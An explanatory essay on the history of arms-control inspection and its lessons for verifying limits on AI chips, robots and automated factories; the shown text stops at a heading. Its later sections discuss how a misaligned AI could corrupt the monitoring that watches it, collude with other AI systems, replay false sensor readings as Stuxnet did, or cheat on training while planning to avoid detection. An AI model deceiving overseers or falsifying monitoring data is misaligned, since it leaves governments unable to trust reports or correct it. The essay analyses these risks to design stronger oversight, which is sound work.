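A limit on robots or factories works only if somebody checks compliance, and rival governments would want to check each other. Inspectors have done similar work since the 1920s, inspecting uranium, missile plants, tank parks and ordinary factories that could make weapons. The historical record shows fairly well what they caught and missed.

### How often to inspect

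The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to bombs. It aims for **timely detection**, which means catching a diversion early enough to act before the country has a bomb. Its inspection schedule depends on how much of each material a country would need for one bomb (a "significant quantity") and how long the country would take to turn it into bomb parts.

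| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Inspectors aim to detect a loss within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Highly enriched uranium | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| Plutonium inside spent reactor fuel | 8 kg | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The inspection goals are a compromise between reliable warning and cost. A country that stole plutonium the day after a monthly check could finish making the bomb parts before the next check. Some American critics have also argued that a skilled designer needs only about an eighth of the quantities the goals assume.

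At large plants, a small percentage error in measurement can amount to enough plutonium for several bombs. Japan's Rokkasho plant has the capacity to separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% error would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. In 2003 Japan reported that its older plant at Tokai had 206 kilograms less plutonium than its records implied, enough for 25 bombs and about 3% of what the plant had separated since 1977. Nobody seems to have stolen any, and officials later cut the figure to 59 kilograms and explained much of the gap by plutonium in waste and mistaken estimates of what the fuel had contained.

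The same approach would work for factories. If a car plant can switch to making tanks in eight weeks, as Cadillac's did, an inspector who comes once a year will probably arrive too late.

### Iran's one-year breakout time

Negotiators of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used breakout time as their main measure, meaning the time Iran would need to produce enough material for its first bomb. American officials estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two to three months. They wanted at least a year, so that governments could detect an attempt to build a bomb, argue about it and respond.

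The deal let Iran enrich uranium with 5,060 of its basic centrifuges. Each does about 0.9 units of enrichment work a year, and one bomb takes about 5,400 units if Iran starts with natural uranium:

5,400 ÷ (5,060 × 0.9) = 1.2 years

Iran could also keep 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium, which would have shortened this to about a year.

The starting stock matters as much as the number of machines. The United States left the deal in 2018, and by June 2025 Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. Nearly all the work needed to enrich it to weapons grade was already done. The same 5,060 centrifuges could have made enough for one bomb from part of that stock in about a week. An inspector who counted only centrifuges would have missed most of the change. Similarly, an agency that limited robot factories but ignored stockpiles of finished robots would badly overestimate its warning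 time.

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran could dispute an inspection of a suspicious site for up to 24 days. The delay was tolerable because uranium dust is very hard to clean up. The same delay could defeat an inspection for robots, which a company could move out of a building in an afternoon.

### Sites that nobody declared

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked the nuclear material Iraq had declared and found all of it. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly building machines to enrich uranium, some of them at Tuwaitha, a complex the inspectors were visiting. Few people were looking for these machines because they used an American method from the Second World War that most experts considered obsolete.

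Iraq also planned to misuse the declared material. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, it began a crash programme to build one bomb from reactor fuel that was under IAEA inspection. Inspectors saw the fuel in November and reported nothing missing. Their visits were about six months apart, so Iraq could have removed the fuel after one visit and used it before the next. Bombing in January 1991 stopped the programme.

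Analysts found some of the first evidence of Iraq's secret enrichment on the clothes of foreign hostages who had been held at Tuwaitha. The IAEA later made such sampling routine. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton cloths, and laboratories check the cloths for particles too small to see.

In 1997 the agency's governing board approved the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that each country can choose to accept. Countries that accept it must declare their uranium mines, research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuge parts, and must let inspectors visit other places at 24 hours' notice. Inspectors already at a nuclear site can demand access to another building there within two hours.

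Sampling has worked well once someone has identified a site. Iran kept inspectors from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran, until August 2003 and renovated it in the meantime, yet the samples still contained enriched uranium. But an exiled opposition group had drawn inspectors' attention to the programme by exposing Iran's main enrichment site in 2002. In Syria, inspectors found uranium particles at a suspected reactor site in June 2008, nine months after Israel bombed it.

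Inspectors may also know that a site exists but have no access to it. Iran declared another enrichment plant, at Isfahan, a day before the June 2025 war began. By November 2026 the IAEA had not verified its exact location, according to i24NEWS's *IAEA raises alarm over lack of access to Iran’s Isfahan enrichment plant* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential IAEA report on the plant. Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026) reports that Iran has also refused access to the sites that Israel and the United States bombed. The strikes badly damaged Iran's enrichment plants, but 17 months later the IAEA knew less than before about what remained.

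### Factories that could make either

UN monitoring of Iraq in the 1990s is the closest match to a warning system for automated industry, because inspectors had to watch ordinary factories. After the 1991 war, the Security Council created a special commission to dismantle Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled the nuclear programme. By the mid-1990s the commission had more than 100 cameras in Iraqi plants. Inspectors tagged machine tools, fermenters and chemical vessels so they could tell if any went missing. From 1996, Iraq and its suppliers also had to report sales of equipment that could have military uses.

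The plant at al-Hakam shows how hard inspection was. Iraq told inspectors in 1991 that the plant made animal feed. Before the war it had produced anthrax and botulinum toxin, which require much the same equipment. Inspectors found the strongest evidence in trade records. Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories grow bacteria, and could not account for 17 tonnes. Iraq's hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the missing medium would have lasted them at least 85 years.

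In July 1995, four years after the first inspections, Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons agents. It revealed much more in August, after Hussein Kamel, who had run its weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. Inspectors supervised the plant's destruction in 1996.

Cameras could show that something was wrong at a plant, but inspectors had to visit to find out what. In autumn 1997 Iraq barred American inspectors and their colleagues stopped work, so nobody could visit the plants. Richard Butler, the head of the commission, reported that Iraq had moved equipment out of view of the cameras, and warned that it could convert some fermenters to making biological agents within hours.

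Import reports missed anything that both buyer and seller wanted to hide. Iraq bought some 380 rocket engines outside the reporting system and disclosed them only in December 2002, after a four-year gap in inspections. Inspectors then concluded that the missile using those engines could exceed Iraq's 150-kilometre range limit, and they destroyed about 70 of the missiles before the American-led invasion in March 2003.

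The monitoring had worked better than many Western governments believed. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles of banned weapons and no revived nuclear programme. Before the war, the CIA had said that high-strength aluminium tubes Iraq was trying to buy were for centrifuges. The IAEA and some American experts correctly thought the tubes were for artillery rockets. Inspectors could show what a tube was suited for but could not prove that Iraq had no secret centrifuge plant.

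An earlier attempt was the Inter-Allied Military Control Commission, which worked in Germany after the First World War, from 1920 to 1927, and had nearly 400 officers at its peak. It supervised the destruction of more than 30,000 artillery pieces and made arms factories close or convert to civilian work. Krupp, the largest gunmaker, turned to products such as locomotives and cash registers.

The commission had to announce its visits to German liaison officers, which gave factories time to hide things. It stopped most inspections for about a year after France and Belgium occupied the Ruhr in 1923. A general inspection beginning in September 1924 still found enough violations for the Allies to delay their withdrawal from Cologne by a year.

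The commission was least able to detect violations outside Germany, where German engineers designed submarines at a Dutch front company and Junkers built aircraft near Moscow. It also left Germany with skilled engineers and large civilian factories, which helped the country rearm after 1933. Destroying Germany's guns reduced its immediate military strength much more than its ability to make new weapons.

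### Counting at the gate and giving notice

Under some treaties, inspectors count weapons instead of judging their purpose. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, and each side posted up to 30 inspectors at one of the other's missile plants. The Soviet plant, at Votkinsk, still made a permitted missile whose first stage resembled that of a banned one. American inspectors checked every vehicle large enough to carry the banned missile and used an X-ray machine to look inside missile canisters.

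Inspection under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty worked well at Russia's Votkinsk missile plant, but it could not reveal production elsewhere. The treaty's inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile built by a different manufacturer. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

An agency that inspects robot factories could use the same method, because even a large factory might send out only a few trucks a day. Inspectors would miss robots that stayed inside to build more robots, so the agency would also need to count incoming parts.

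The 1990 Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited NATO and the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact to 20,000 tanks each between the Atlantic and the Urals, and also limited their artillery, armoured vehicles and aircraft. Countries destroyed or converted more than 70,000 pieces of equipment. But before the treaty was ready to sign, the Soviet Union had moved tens of thousands of others east of the Urals, where the limits did not apply.

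The Vienna Document, a related European agreement, covers troop movements. Governments must give 42 days' notice of an exercise with at least 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, and invite observers if it has at least 13,000 troops. In 2017 Russia and Belarus announced an exercise with 12,700 troops, just below the threshold for observers, but Western governments thought the real number was several times higher. Governments also don't have to give advance notice of a snap exercise if their own troops weren't told in advance, as with the one Russia held before it seized Crimea.

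### What is left in late 2026

| Regime | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| IAEA inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty | In force in almost every country, but with no access to Iran's bombed sites |
| Additional Protocol | In force in more than 140 countries; Iran stopped applying it in 2021 |
| UN monitoring of Iraq | The Security Council closed it in 2007 |
| 2015 Iran deal | UN sanctions returned in September 2025, and Iran considers the deal over |
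| INF Treaty | Ended in 2019 |
| CFE Treaty | Russia left in 2023, and NATO members suspended it |
| Vienna Document | Nominally in force; Russia stopped sending its annual data in 2023 |
| New START | Expired in February 2026 |

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Inspectors could choose a missile and count the warheads on it, until the pandemic stopped inspections in 2020. Inspections never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) says the treaty's expiry left the two countries without a bilateral limit for the first time in decades, and mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Russia had offered to keep the limits, but the United States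 wanted a better agreement that included China.

The presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and announced a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

Most of these arrangements ended because a government no longer wanted them, though inspectors had often done their jobs well until then. A warning system that depends on a treaty therefore needs records and sensors that each country can keep using after the treaty lapses.

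### Four proposals for checking AI

Recent proposals borrow heavily from nuclear inspection but mostly aim to control the development of AI. In Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, the aim is to check any project that uses thousands of AI chips for months. Inspectors would have to confirm that declared work is what its owner claims, and that nobody is doing undeclared work. The study describes six ways to do this, which it calls layers:

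1. security features inside the chips, which log what they run;
2. network taps, which copy the data passing between chips;
3. sensors such as power meters, which show whether the declared work accounts for all the computing;
4. whistleblower programmes;
5. interviews with staff;
6. national intelligence agencies.

Any one of the six layers, if complete, could in principle verify an agreement alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. The last three could provide some assurance fairly soon, but cheaters could probably evade the first three until engineers solve a list of open problems.

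This design is good against a cheating government but weaker against a misaligned AI with no human accomplices. Whistleblowers and interviews are useless if nobody at the company knows about the plot. Intelligence agencies might still intercept the AI's messages, but they couldn't recruit an informer. Most of the remaining protection would come from the three technical layers, which are the least ready and would work only if the AI couldn't tamper with the equipment.

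*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends keeping track of chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could immediately start visiting declared sites, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none are removed. But most of the methods it lists would take years to develop. One of the more practical ideas is to restrict the connection between each group of about 128 chips and the outside world. Each group could still be used to answer users' questions, but groups could not be efficiently combined to train a large model.

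It also describes a way to account for computing time. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 H100 chips, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, and the owner can explain 6.9 million of them. At half their maximum speed, the chips could do about 5 × 10^23 calculations in the 300,000 unexplained chip-hours.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would ban any training run above 10^24 calculations. That 4% gap in one month's accounts would cover half the calculations needed to reach that limit. As at Rokkasho, a small percentage error in a large plant's accounts can hide a significant amount.

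MIRI's agreement would also require monitoring for training runs above 10^22 calculations and require any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be kept in a monitored building. At half speed, a cluster of exactly 16 would take about 15 days to reach the monitoring threshold and four years to reach the ban threshold, while a hidden cluster of 10,000 would reach the ban threshold in 56 hours. The size limit therefore gives inspectors plenty of time only if they don't miss a large site.

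A similar text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, gives governments 120 days to find their larger clusters and move them to declared sites. The hidden 10,000-chip cluster could complete about 50 banned runs in that time. Under the draft, a run needing approval can go ahead if the new inspection agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the deadline. An understaffed agency would have to keep extending deadlines or let runs through unchecked.

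*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) is a scenario that the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of new chips, locate existing ones and put them in data centres that both can audit. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, says the group expects 98.5% of existing chips to be traced. It calculates that a secret project using the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

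The project estimates with 80% confidence that China could divert 0.1 to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power if it started a year before the deal. The smuggling evidence suggests that this range may be too low, since even Epoch AI's lowest plausible figure for chips smuggled to China by the end of 2025 is about 1.4% of the world's stock. The comparison is imperfect because smugglers had about three years, and the plan's controls would be much tighter than today's. But a government that wanted to hide chips could do more than most smugglers.

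At least the hidden stock would be hard to enlarge, because both countries would control the factories that make new chips. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview about the plan, say the monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the cost of a new data centre. An increase that small shouldn't be enough to prevent monitoring.

Alexander describes the agreement as "trustless", meaning that it should work even if each side expects the other to cheat. Friedman replies in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that each side would still have to trust the first declarations, the monitoring hardware and the inspectors. He adds that monitoring can show whether a country has broken an agreement but doesn't give the country a reason to stay in it. New START supports Friedman's point, since both countries let the limits expire even though they could count the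 missiles.

Plan A also confines AI-driven industrial growth to special economic zones that all parties monitor closely. This would help inspectors know where to look and help them stop one country from secretly outgrowing the other. It would help much less if the same misaligned AI were running approved factories in both countries.

### What carries over to robots and factories

Nuclear inspectors can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium because nobody can build a nuclear bomb without one or the other. Robots have no equivalent material for inspectors to track, because their steel, motors and batteries come from ordinary industry and a designer who runs short of one part can often use another.

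AI chips are the closest substitute. Only a few factories make them, and an AI needs them to run. But counting chips wouldn't show how many weapons the AI has, because the same large data centre can design drugs or command an army. Drones and robots can also run on much simpler chips than data centres use. Chip controls could still limit how many copies of an AI run at once, and inspectors would know which buildings to switch off.

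Another difference is that a state with a secret weapons programme knows it is cheating. Iraqi officials knew what al-Hakam was for, and inspectors could look for contradictions, catch trucks leaving or wait for a defector. If an AI has deceived the government, the officials who sign a declaration may believe it is true. Refusing an inspection is also weaker evidence of cheating, because an innocent company may want to protect trade secrets and a hostile AI may recommend full cooperation.

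But a deceived government could help inspectors by letting them in without notice, seizing records and ordering a company to stop its machines, all without a 24-day dispute. So inspectors should work with the government but verify its figures, especially if AI systems helped to compile them. They should get figures on parts from the suppliers and then count the robots themselves. In Iraq, the imports of growth medium were suspicious regardless of what officials believed about the plant.

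Inspection would help less against a seizure. An agency could measure an army's exposure by counting its drones, as CFE inspectors counted tanks, but the count wouldn't reveal tampering with the software.

An agency might also need more inspections than its inspectors could carry out. The IAEA makes about 3,000 visits a year. Visiting each of 10,000 industrial sites every eight weeks, to match Cadillac's conversion time, would take 65,000 visits a year. If the number of sites doubled the next year, it would take 130,000. The agency could reduce visits by using cameras and gate sensors, and by inspecting plants less often if the tools they would need to make weapons had been removed. General-purpose robots could switch to military work too fast for any inspection schedule to catch, so the agency would have to limit their number in advance.

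## Keeping the warning system independent of the AI it watches

Cameras and gate sensors let inspectors cover more factories than they could visit, but someone has to review the data. If an agency gives that job to an AI, the agency's warnings may depend on the system it is trying to monitor. **Compromised monitoring** means that the system under suspicion, or another system cooperating with it, collects or interprets the indicators.

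Shulman described the result to Patel as a "Potemkin village", in which people lose control of their AI systems but keep receiving good reports. He added that many safety plans rely on one AI to police the others, which fails if all of them would welcome a takeover.

*AI and expertise*, Martin's article for the CIA's in-house journal, describes intelligence as work in which decision-makers delegate both their senses and their sense-making. They can be misled by a false meter reading, even if the analyst is honest, or by a dishonest summary of accurate readings. A designer should therefore trace each indicator from the instrument to the minister and note every point where an AI could change it. If there is such a point, a reassuring report is worth very little, because it would arrive whether or not anything was wrong.

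### Stuxnet

Stuxnet was malware that damaged centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two separate attacks in the malware's code. The earlier one recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then replayed them in a loop while it raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges, so the control-room screens showed nothing unusual. Automatic alarms used the same readings and would have stayed silent too.

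The later attack, from 2009, raised the centrifuges' speed from 63,000 revolutions a minute to 84,600 for a quarter of an hour. About a month later, it slowed them almost to a stop before bringing them back up. Any screen that took the speed from the infected controllers would have kept showing the last normal value.

Iran's centrifuges broke so often that a few more failures did not look like sabotage. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* puts the normal failure rate at up to 10% a year and reports that a major problem hit at least 11 cascades (groups of 164 centrifuges) between November 2009 and late January 2010. Those 11 cascades held about 1,800 centrifuges, of which perhaps 45 would normally fail in three months.

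International inspectors didn't rely on the plant's screens, so they could see that fewer cascades were running, but they couldn't tell why from that alone. Langner warns that the trouble at Natanz in 2009 could have had a cause other than Stuxnet, and that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected.

VirusBlokAda, a little-known Belarusian antivirus company, came across the newer version of the malware in 2010. This version was easier to notice because its makers had given it more ways to spread. Someone had uploaded the older version to a public virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it, so defenders had a sample for about three years before they recognised the threat.

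Langner thinks the plant's staff could have discovered the speed attack much sooner by taking off their ear protectors. They would have heard a hall full of centrifuges slow down and speed up again, whatever the screens showed.

### How much analysis AI does already

Intelligence agencies would probably supply many warnings of a hostile buildup, and they are giving AI a growing share of their analysis. According to GovExec's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), CIA deputy director Michael Ellis said in April that AI would help draft key judgments and flag trends for analysts to review. The CIA had more than 300 AI projects last year. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade and said humans would stay involved, but Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that the agency had already produced one report without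 them.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, matters more for spotting factories. Its analysts use computer vision to detect objects. Bredenkamp (2026), in *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*, expects the agency's intake of data to more than triple by the 2032 fiscal year. If the number of analysts stayed the same, the share of data they could look at would fall to less than a third of what it is now. Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* describes a label that the NGA puts on products made entirely by AI. Readers can use the label to see which products to treat with caution, but it doesn't give them another way to check the contents.

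The National Security Agency wants similar help with tasks that take days or weeks (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Outsiders can't tell how far any of this has gone, because agencies use AI almost entirely in secret (Privacy International, *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*).

None of these agencies has reported that a misaligned AI distorted its analysis, but they might not notice if one did. In *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*, Graves (2026) points out that an AI may choose and rank the evidence before an analyst sees it. Graves compares this to Kim Philby, the Soviet spy who ran the anti-Soviet section of British intelligence. Besides stealing secrets, Philby could help decide what his colleagues believed about the Soviet Union.

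Graves proposes that agencies vet their AI models repeatedly, as they do staff with security clearances, and keep a list of the reports each model has influenced. If a model turned out to be unreliable, officials would know which judgments to reopen. They could reopen them only if they had also kept the original images and messages, which are expensive to store for years.

### Looking inside the model

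Another approach is to examine the AI's internal activity instead of trusting what it writes. *Natural language autoencoders*, a method from Anthropic, use two language models. One describes a pattern of internal activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the pattern from the description (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). Graves reports that the method has already revealed things that a model's answers did not, including a case in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, cheated on a training task while internally considering how to avoid detection.

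Tools that read a model's internal activity are becoming more necessary. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there is less for a reader to check. Anthropic already bases some of its working monitors on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

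They are not fully independent either, because the translators are language models and could share flaws with the model they describe. Anthropic also asked Claude to review the company's risk assessment, and included the review in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Claude might well find mistakes in the assessment, but its approval is no evidence that Claude can be trusted.

### Sensors with seals and signatures

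Nuclear inspectors assume that the owner of a plant might lie to them, so they bring their own instruments. A traditional IAEA seal is a metal cap that closes over the ends of a wire. Technicians record the random scratches inside the cap before an inspector uses it, then check that they match when it comes back. The agency's cameras sit in cases that show whether someone has opened them, and newer cameras add a digital signature to each picture, which is a number calculated from the picture and a secret key. If someone changes the picture without the key, the signature no longer matches it.

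Signatures can also protect the owner. During the Cold War, American scientists wanted to put earthquake sensors in the Soviet Union to check limits on nuclear tests. The Soviets would want to read every message to make sure the sensors weren't spying on anything else, while the Americans would want to know that nobody had altered the data. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, worked on signatures that let the host read a message but not forge one. A robot maker worried about trade secrets could use the same arrangement.

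A signature proves which sensor produced a reading and that nobody changed it afterwards, but people still have to visit to check that the sensor is accurate and in the right place. If 10,000 sites had 20 sensors each, and each sensor needed an hour of checking a year, the work would take about 110 full-time inspectors, not counting travel. The agency would also have to make the sensors and keep the signing keys on equipment that no suspect AI designed or runs, which probably means older, simpler and more expensive hardware.

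### Measurements that have to agree

Another check is to compare the electricity metered going into a data centre with the heat coming out. The electricity leaves as heat, so the two should match. If the heat is greater, the site has a source of power that the meter isn't recording.

The numbers in this example are invented. A data centre's electricity meter reads 100 megawatts, with a typical error of 0.5 megawatts. An inspector measures the flow and warming of the cooling water to work out how much heat is leaving, with a typical error of 3 megawatts. If the two errors are independent, the typical error in the difference is

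√(0.5² + 3²) = 3.04 megawatts

The agency decides to investigate when the heat exceeds the electricity by more than twice this, or 6.1 megawatts. An honest site would then cause a false alarm about one time in 44. A hidden load of exactly 6.1 megawatts would set off the alarm only half the time, since errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. To be caught 95% of the time, the hidden load has to be larger by another 1.645 typical errors:

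6.1 + 1.645 × 3.04 = 11.1 megawatts

By Koopmanschap and Barten's rule of thumb, that is enough for about 11,000 H100-equivalents.

The agency could improve on this by averaging many readings, which reduces random errors but doesn't correct a badly calibrated instrument. The table assumes that 2 of the heat meter's 3 megawatts of error, and all of the electricity meter's error, come from calibration.

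| Method | Typical error in the difference | Hidden load caught 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| One reading | 3.0 megawatts | 11 megawatts |
| Average of 30 daily readings | 2.1 megawatts | 7.7 megawatts |
| One reading with a heat meter accurate to 1 megawatt | 1.1 megawatts | 4.1 megawatts |

Better meters help more than a month of extra readings, though installing them may require shutting down part of the cooling system. At a one-gigawatt site, the same percentage errors mean a single reading could miss 100 megawatts, roughly the computer power of an entire building at Abilene, so it would be better to measure each building separately.

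False alarms are another drawback. One round of checks at 10,000 honest sites would produce about 230, and somebody would have to explain each one.

Energy use is harder to account for in factories than in data centres because heat escapes through open doors and leaves with hot products. Inspectors can track materials instead, since the metal that enters a robot factory should equal the metal in finished robots, scrap and stock. But if one AI compiles the records of both what enters and what is accounted for, it can make them match whatever has happened inside.

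Like other checks for undeclared activity, these balances would not expose a buildup that people had approved.

### Buying from separate suppliers

An agency could have two companies' AI systems analyse the same images and send any disagreement to a person. Suppose each system misses 10% of hostile sites. If their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of hostile sites will get past both. But AI companies train their models on much the same text and images, so the models may share blind spots. If half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, 5.3% of hostile sites will get past both.

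The CIA already plans to buy from several companies because, Ellis said, it "cannot allow the whims of a single company" to limit its use of AI. That justifies having a spare supplier, but it doesn't require the suppliers' models to be different or the agency to run them side by side. And if Shulman is right that misaligned systems might act together, two of them could agree on a false answer even if they shared no blind spots.

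For some jobs, the second system needn't be an AI. A short program that people wrote and can read is enough to compare two meters, and it can't collude with an AI. It would be useless for finding a disguised factory in a satellite image.

### People checking a random sample

Many agencies don't have enough staff to check everything by hand. An IT official at the US Agriculture Department called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after staff cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

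A random sample takes far less work. If an AI has falsified the records of 1% of sites, the chance that inspectors find at least one of them by visiting 300 at random is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95%

This hardly depends on the total number of sites, so 300 visits are about as good for 30,000 sites as for 10,000. Likewise, if the NGA collects three times as much satellite imagery, its analysts won't have to check three times as many images by eye to find out whether the AI is misreading 1% of them. But they will have to stay practiced enough to read images unaided, which means spending some time on work a machine could do faster.

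Sampling is much worse at finding a single hostile site. If one site in 10,000 is hostile, 300 random visits have only a 3% chance of including it. At two weeks each, those visits would also keep about a dozen teams busy all year. The agency would do better to use random visits to test whether its records have been falsified, and to send other teams to the sites that look suspicious. Someone should draw the sample with dice or a lottery machine, not with software the AI could influence, and the AI shouldn't learn the result before the visits.

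The findings also have to reach officials without passing through a suspect system. Inspectors could report in person, with their notes on paper, once a month or more often if a hostile industry might double within a month.

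## Buildups that were watched and not stopped

A government may not act even when an accurate warning reaches a minister in time. Since 1933, foreign governments have watched four large military buildups for years without stopping them. Governments did act in four other cases, sometimes with far less warning.

### German rearmament, 1933 to 1939

The Treaty of Versailles banned Germany from having an air force. *British Estimates of German Military Strength and Intentions 1934-1939* (Purves, 1966) records that at the beginning of 1933 Britain's Air Ministry thought Germany had at least 127 aircraft suitable for military use. A Foreign Office memorandum of February 1934 counted 338, including 62 still under construction. Even without those 62, the number had more than doubled in about a year. In March 1934 Winston Churchill told Parliament that Germany was "rapidly arming" and that "no one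 will stop her".

Germany made little effort to hide this. In June 1933 an official at the German Air Ministry told the British air attaché that secrecy was useless. The official took the remark back when Britain protested, but the attaché believed the German government had arranged the conversation to see how Britain would react.

Observers disagreed far more about how many civil aircraft Germany could convert for war. The Air Ministry thought about 250. One member of Parliament estimated 1,099 in March 1934 and 1,800 in July, and Lord Rothermere's newspapers put the number at roughly 2,400. Interest in the question faded around the start of 1935, as new military aircraft became less like civilian ones.

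Historians disagree about how good the British estimates were. Purves concludes that the government and the public were well informed about most aspects of German rearmament. *The Ultimate Enemy* (Wark 2010, first published in 1985) argues that faulty intelligence assessments were crucial in shaping appeasement. Purves had to rely mainly on published documents, while Wark could use government files. The two historians also ask somewhat different questions. Analysts could count aircraft fairly well and still misjudge what Germany could do with them.

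British officials were too relaxed about the German buildup in 1935 and 1936, then too pessimistic until the autumn of 1938. Military planners in 1936 expected bombing to kill or wound up to 150,000 people in London in the first week of a war. The Blitz killed about 43,000 people in the whole country over eight months in 1940 and 1941. A British unit that studied German industry gave clear warnings from the start, but the warnings mostly made ministers more anxious to avoid a war.

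Britain and France could have enforced the treaty while Germany was still weak. When German troops entered the demilitarised Rhineland in March 1936, only about 3,000 of them crossed the Rhine. French generals counted police and party militias as soldiers, put the German force at nearly 300,000, and told their government that it would have to mobilise the army to drive the Germans out.

Britain could also have rearmed sooner. Stanley Baldwin, then prime minister, told Parliament in 1936 that he had not asked voters for permission to rearm three years earlier because he doubted that "this pacific democracy would have rallied to that cry", as quoted in *Britain and the Coming of War*. In 1935 Britain had also agreed to let the German navy grow to 35% of the size of the British navy, authorising growth that had until then violated a treaty.

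The warning was still useful. Britain began expanding its air force in 1934 and building radar stations soon afterwards, and both helped it survive in 1940.

### North Korea, 1992 to 2006

North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium in a single batch, but in 1992 samples taken by IAEA inspectors pointed to several batches. In February 1993 the IAEA demanded access to two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later it announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. American intelligence agencies thought that year that North Korea probably had enough plutonium for one or two bombs, but outsiders still don't know whether the agencies were right.

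The best opportunity for a military strike came in the spring of 1994, when North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods contained enough plutonium for about five bombs. The Pentagon drew up plans to bomb the site, but commanders estimated that a full-scale war would kill or wound 52,000 American and 490,000 South Korean troops in its first 90 days. Seoul was also within range of North Korean artillery.

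Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in June 1994, and in October North Korea agreed to freeze the reactor in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. Inspectors watched the frozen site for eight years. The agreement collapsed at the end of 2002, after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea expelled the inspectors and extracted the plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel rods. At the time, the United States was preparing to invade Iraq, and China did not want its neighbour's government to fall. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, more than 13 years after the IAEA had demanded access.

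The freeze makes this case hard to classify. It delayed the plutonium programme by several years, perhaps about as long as a bombing raid would have, and nobody died. But it left the fuel rods in North Korea, so the country could restart the programme within months.

### China's artificial islands, 2013 to 2016

In late 2013, Chinese dredgers began piling sand onto seven reefs in the Spratly Islands, a part of the South China Sea that several countries claim. The Philippines published aerial photographs in May 2014. The Pentagon estimated that China had created about 500 acres of land by that December and 2,900 acres six months later, doubling the area about every ten weeks. The total reached roughly 3,200 acres (13 square kilometres) by the end of 2015. These estimates were probably accurate, since anyone with a clear satellite image could measure the islands.

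The islands' purpose was easier to dispute. China said they would support fishing, weather forecasting and rescue at sea, and it did build lighthouses. President Xi Jinping said at the White House in September 2015 that China had no intention of militarising them. Three of the islands had runways about three kilometres long, which could serve rescue aircraft or fighters. By the end of 2016, satellite images showed what looked like anti-aircraft guns on all seven islands.

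The United States sailed a destroyer past one of the islands in October 2015. In July 2016 an international tribunal ruled against most of China's claims to the surrounding sea. Neither had any effect on the islands. The US Navy could have blocked the dredgers, but that would have risked a war over reefs whose ownership the United States took no position on. Vietnam and other claimants had also enlarged reefs, though by much less, and no agreement limited the size of an island.

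### China's missile silos since 2020

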